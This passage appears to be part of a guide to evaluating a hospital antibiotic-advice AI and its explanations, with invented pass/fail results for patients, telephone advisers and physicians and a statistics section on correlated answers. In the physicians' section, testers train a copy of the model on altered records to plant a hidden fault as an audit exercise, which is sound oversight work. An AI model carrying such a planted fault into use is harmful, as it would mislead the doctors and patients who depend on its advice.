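| What would change the advice? | 500 who later get pus on their tonsils and swollen glands | 150 | 70% | 153 |
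| When should you seek help? | 600 who are still ill with a bacterial infection after ten days | 120 | 80% | 172 |

The version has to pass on every question. A very high score on the first can't make up for a low score on the last, because a patient who knows she was told not to take antibiotics may still not know when to see a doctor.

Medicine has a precedent for such tests. According to the FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), the agency sometimes requires companies to test whether consumers understand the label of a drug sold without a prescription. If some groups, such as people with diabetes, shouldn't take the drug, the FDA may also recommend a test in which people decide whether it is suitable for them personally.

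The antibiotic app needs the same second step, because its advice is unsafe for toddlers and may not suit people with weakened immune systems. The tester would recruit some parents of small children and some people with weakened immune systems, and ask them whether they should rely on the app. This checks more than comprehension, since a parent might understand the sentence "This advice is for adults only" and still enter her son's symptoms.

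### Telephone advisers

The hospital needs to know whether advisers send the right callers to a doctor. It recruits 120 advisers and randomly assigns half of them to a screen with explanations, which shows a coloured banner, the system's limits and the symptoms it used. The other half see only the recommendation. Each adviser handles 20 simulated calls and has four minutes for each.

Three of the 20 recommendations are wrong, and the adviser can discover this from what the callers say. In one call the patient is a toddler. In another, the caller mentions swollen glands after the adviser has filled in the form. In the third, the patient takes a drug that suppresses the immune system. Stumpf and colleagues suggest the same proportion of mistakes for a test with medical images, because people who see many errors soon stop trusting a system.

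The advisers can't give a meaningful first answer, so the tester replaces RAIR and RSR with two simpler figures. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 real calls involve wrong advice that an adviser could catch, and the hospital will let 40 through. Advisers then have to escalate 80% of the wrong advice. The hospital's doctors can see 980 callers who don't need them, out of the other 9,800, so advisers also have to handle 90% of the correct advice themselves. The invented results are:

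| | Recommendation only | With explanations | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice escalated | 58% | 71% | 80% |
| Correct advice handled without a doctor | 88% | 97% | 90% |
| All calls handled correctly | 84% | 93% | None |

This version fails because advisers still miss wrong advice in 58 of every 200 calls that contain it (29%), even though the explanations help in every row and a supplier would be tempted to advertise the 93%. The hospital could ask the developers to block recommendations for children and run the test again with other advisers. The results may also be optimistic, because advisers who meet wrong advice three times in 20 calls could well be more alert than those who meet it once in 50.

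### Physicians

The physicians' test checks whether they can find a fault in the model. The tester trains a copy of the network on altered records so that it treats swollen lymph nodes as a sign of a virus. Each of 20 infectious-disease physicians has half an hour to study the copy's recommendations and explanations and to try changing symptoms. A physician succeeds if she identifies the fault and describes a patient it would harm.

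Other physicians work with an unaltered copy, so the tester can count false alarms. A third group gets the faulty copy without explanations, to show whether the explanations help physicians find the fault. The tester also has to repeat the faithfulness test on the faulty copy, because the physicians are supposed to find a fault in the model, not in the explanation program.

Suppose three physicians will review every new version of the system, and the hospital wants at most one such fault in 100 to escape all of them. If each physician finds 80% of faults, the share that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the hospital sets the pass mark at 80%.

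In the test, 17 of the 20 physicians find the fault, which is 85%, the same score as 170 of 200 patients, but the lower end of the confidence interval is only 64.0%. If physicians found only 64% of faults, three of them together would miss 4.7%. The version therefore fails, although the physicians may well be good enough.

A hospital that can't recruit more physicians for the test could have five review each new version instead of three. Even if each finds only 64% of faults, all five would miss only about 0.6%. This calculation is valid only if the physicians' mistakes are independent. Physicians who learned from the same textbook may all overlook the same fault, so the real figure would probably be higher.

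### More cases or more physicians

Giving each of the 20 physicians ten faulty copies produces 200 answers, but these provide less information than answers from 200 different physicians, because answers from the same physician tend to be alike. A physician who habitually changes one symptom at a time will probably find most of the faults, while one who only reads the explanations may miss most of them. In the extreme case, each physician finds either every fault or none, and the nine copies after the first add no information about how common good reviewers are.

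Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if a physician's answers are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 if they always match. When each physician gives *k* answers, the total is worth roughly this many independent answers:

total answers ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With an invented ρ of 0.3 and a pass mark of 80%, the options look like this:

| Physicians | Faulty copies each | Total answers | Worth about | Correct answers needed |
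|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 | 182 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 | 177 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 172 |

Giving the 20 physicians 100 copies each would raise the effective number of independent answers only from 54 to 65, and no number of copies could raise it above 67. Doubling the number of physicians would raise it much more. The tester would have to estimate ρ from a pilot, and the formula is only approximate for so few people. The telephone advisers' results need the same correction, because each adviser handles three wrong recommendations.

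Extra copies are still useful if they contain different faults. If twenty physicians all find the problem with the lymph nodes, this shows only that physicians can find that fault. A sensible plan would be to recruit as many physicians as possible and give each a few faults from a larger set.

### Passing the wrong test

Researchers often recruit crowd workers or students instead of the people who will use a system. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. Suh and colleagues found many tests that used students and several that used only two or three experts.

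Crowd workers could reasonably take the patients' test, as long as they include people who are old, ill or poor readers. They couldn't take the physicians' test, because someone who doesn't know what swollen lymph nodes usually indicate would miss the fault however good the explanation was. Testing less specialised physicians in place of radiologists might instead exaggerate the benefit, because correct explanations seemed to help the less specialised physicians more in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues.

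Some researchers have proposed using language models instead of human participants. Sokol and Vogt doubted in 2024 that this would produce meaningful results, because every setting in which people use explanations is different. Models have improved a lot since then, and a developer could sensibly use one to find confusing sentences before recruiting anyone. But if a model answers all three patient questions correctly, this shows only that the text contains the answers, and a feverish patient might still not find them.

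A pooled score can hide a group for which an explanation doesn't work. Suppose 172 of the 200 patients know when to seek help, which is just enough to pass:

| Patients | Correct | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 147 | 160 | 92% |
| Limited English | 25 | 40 | 63% |
| **All** | **172** | **200** | **86%** |

The app would be unsafe for the second group. Reporting their score separately would help, but with only 40 people, the group would need 37 correct answers to pass. The hospital would do better to recruit 200 people with limited English and test them separately. Pooling different audiences is worse. If 185 of 200 patients and 9 of 20 physicians passed their tests, the combined score of 194 out of 220 would exceed an 80% pass mark, even though most of the physicians missed the fault.

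The developer can also turn a failure into a pass by changing the rules after seeing the results, even though patients understand the app no better. With 170 correct answers out of 200, it could argue that a pass mark of 79% was always more realistic. It could also exclude two of the patients who answered wrongly, claiming that they weren't paying attention. That would make the result 170 out of 198, with a lower end of 80.3%, and the app would pass.

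Repeated attempts have a similar effect. An explanation that exactly 80% of patients understand has about a one in 50 chance of passing. If the developer tests five such explanations and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one passes rises to roughly one in ten.

The hospital can prevent most of this by having the developer write down, before the test, the questions, pass marks, sample sizes, subgroups and reasons for excluding participants, and leave a copy with someone who doesn't work for the developer. The developer should also report every test it runs. If the pass marks turn out to be unreasonable, the hospital can change them for the next test, which should use new participants.
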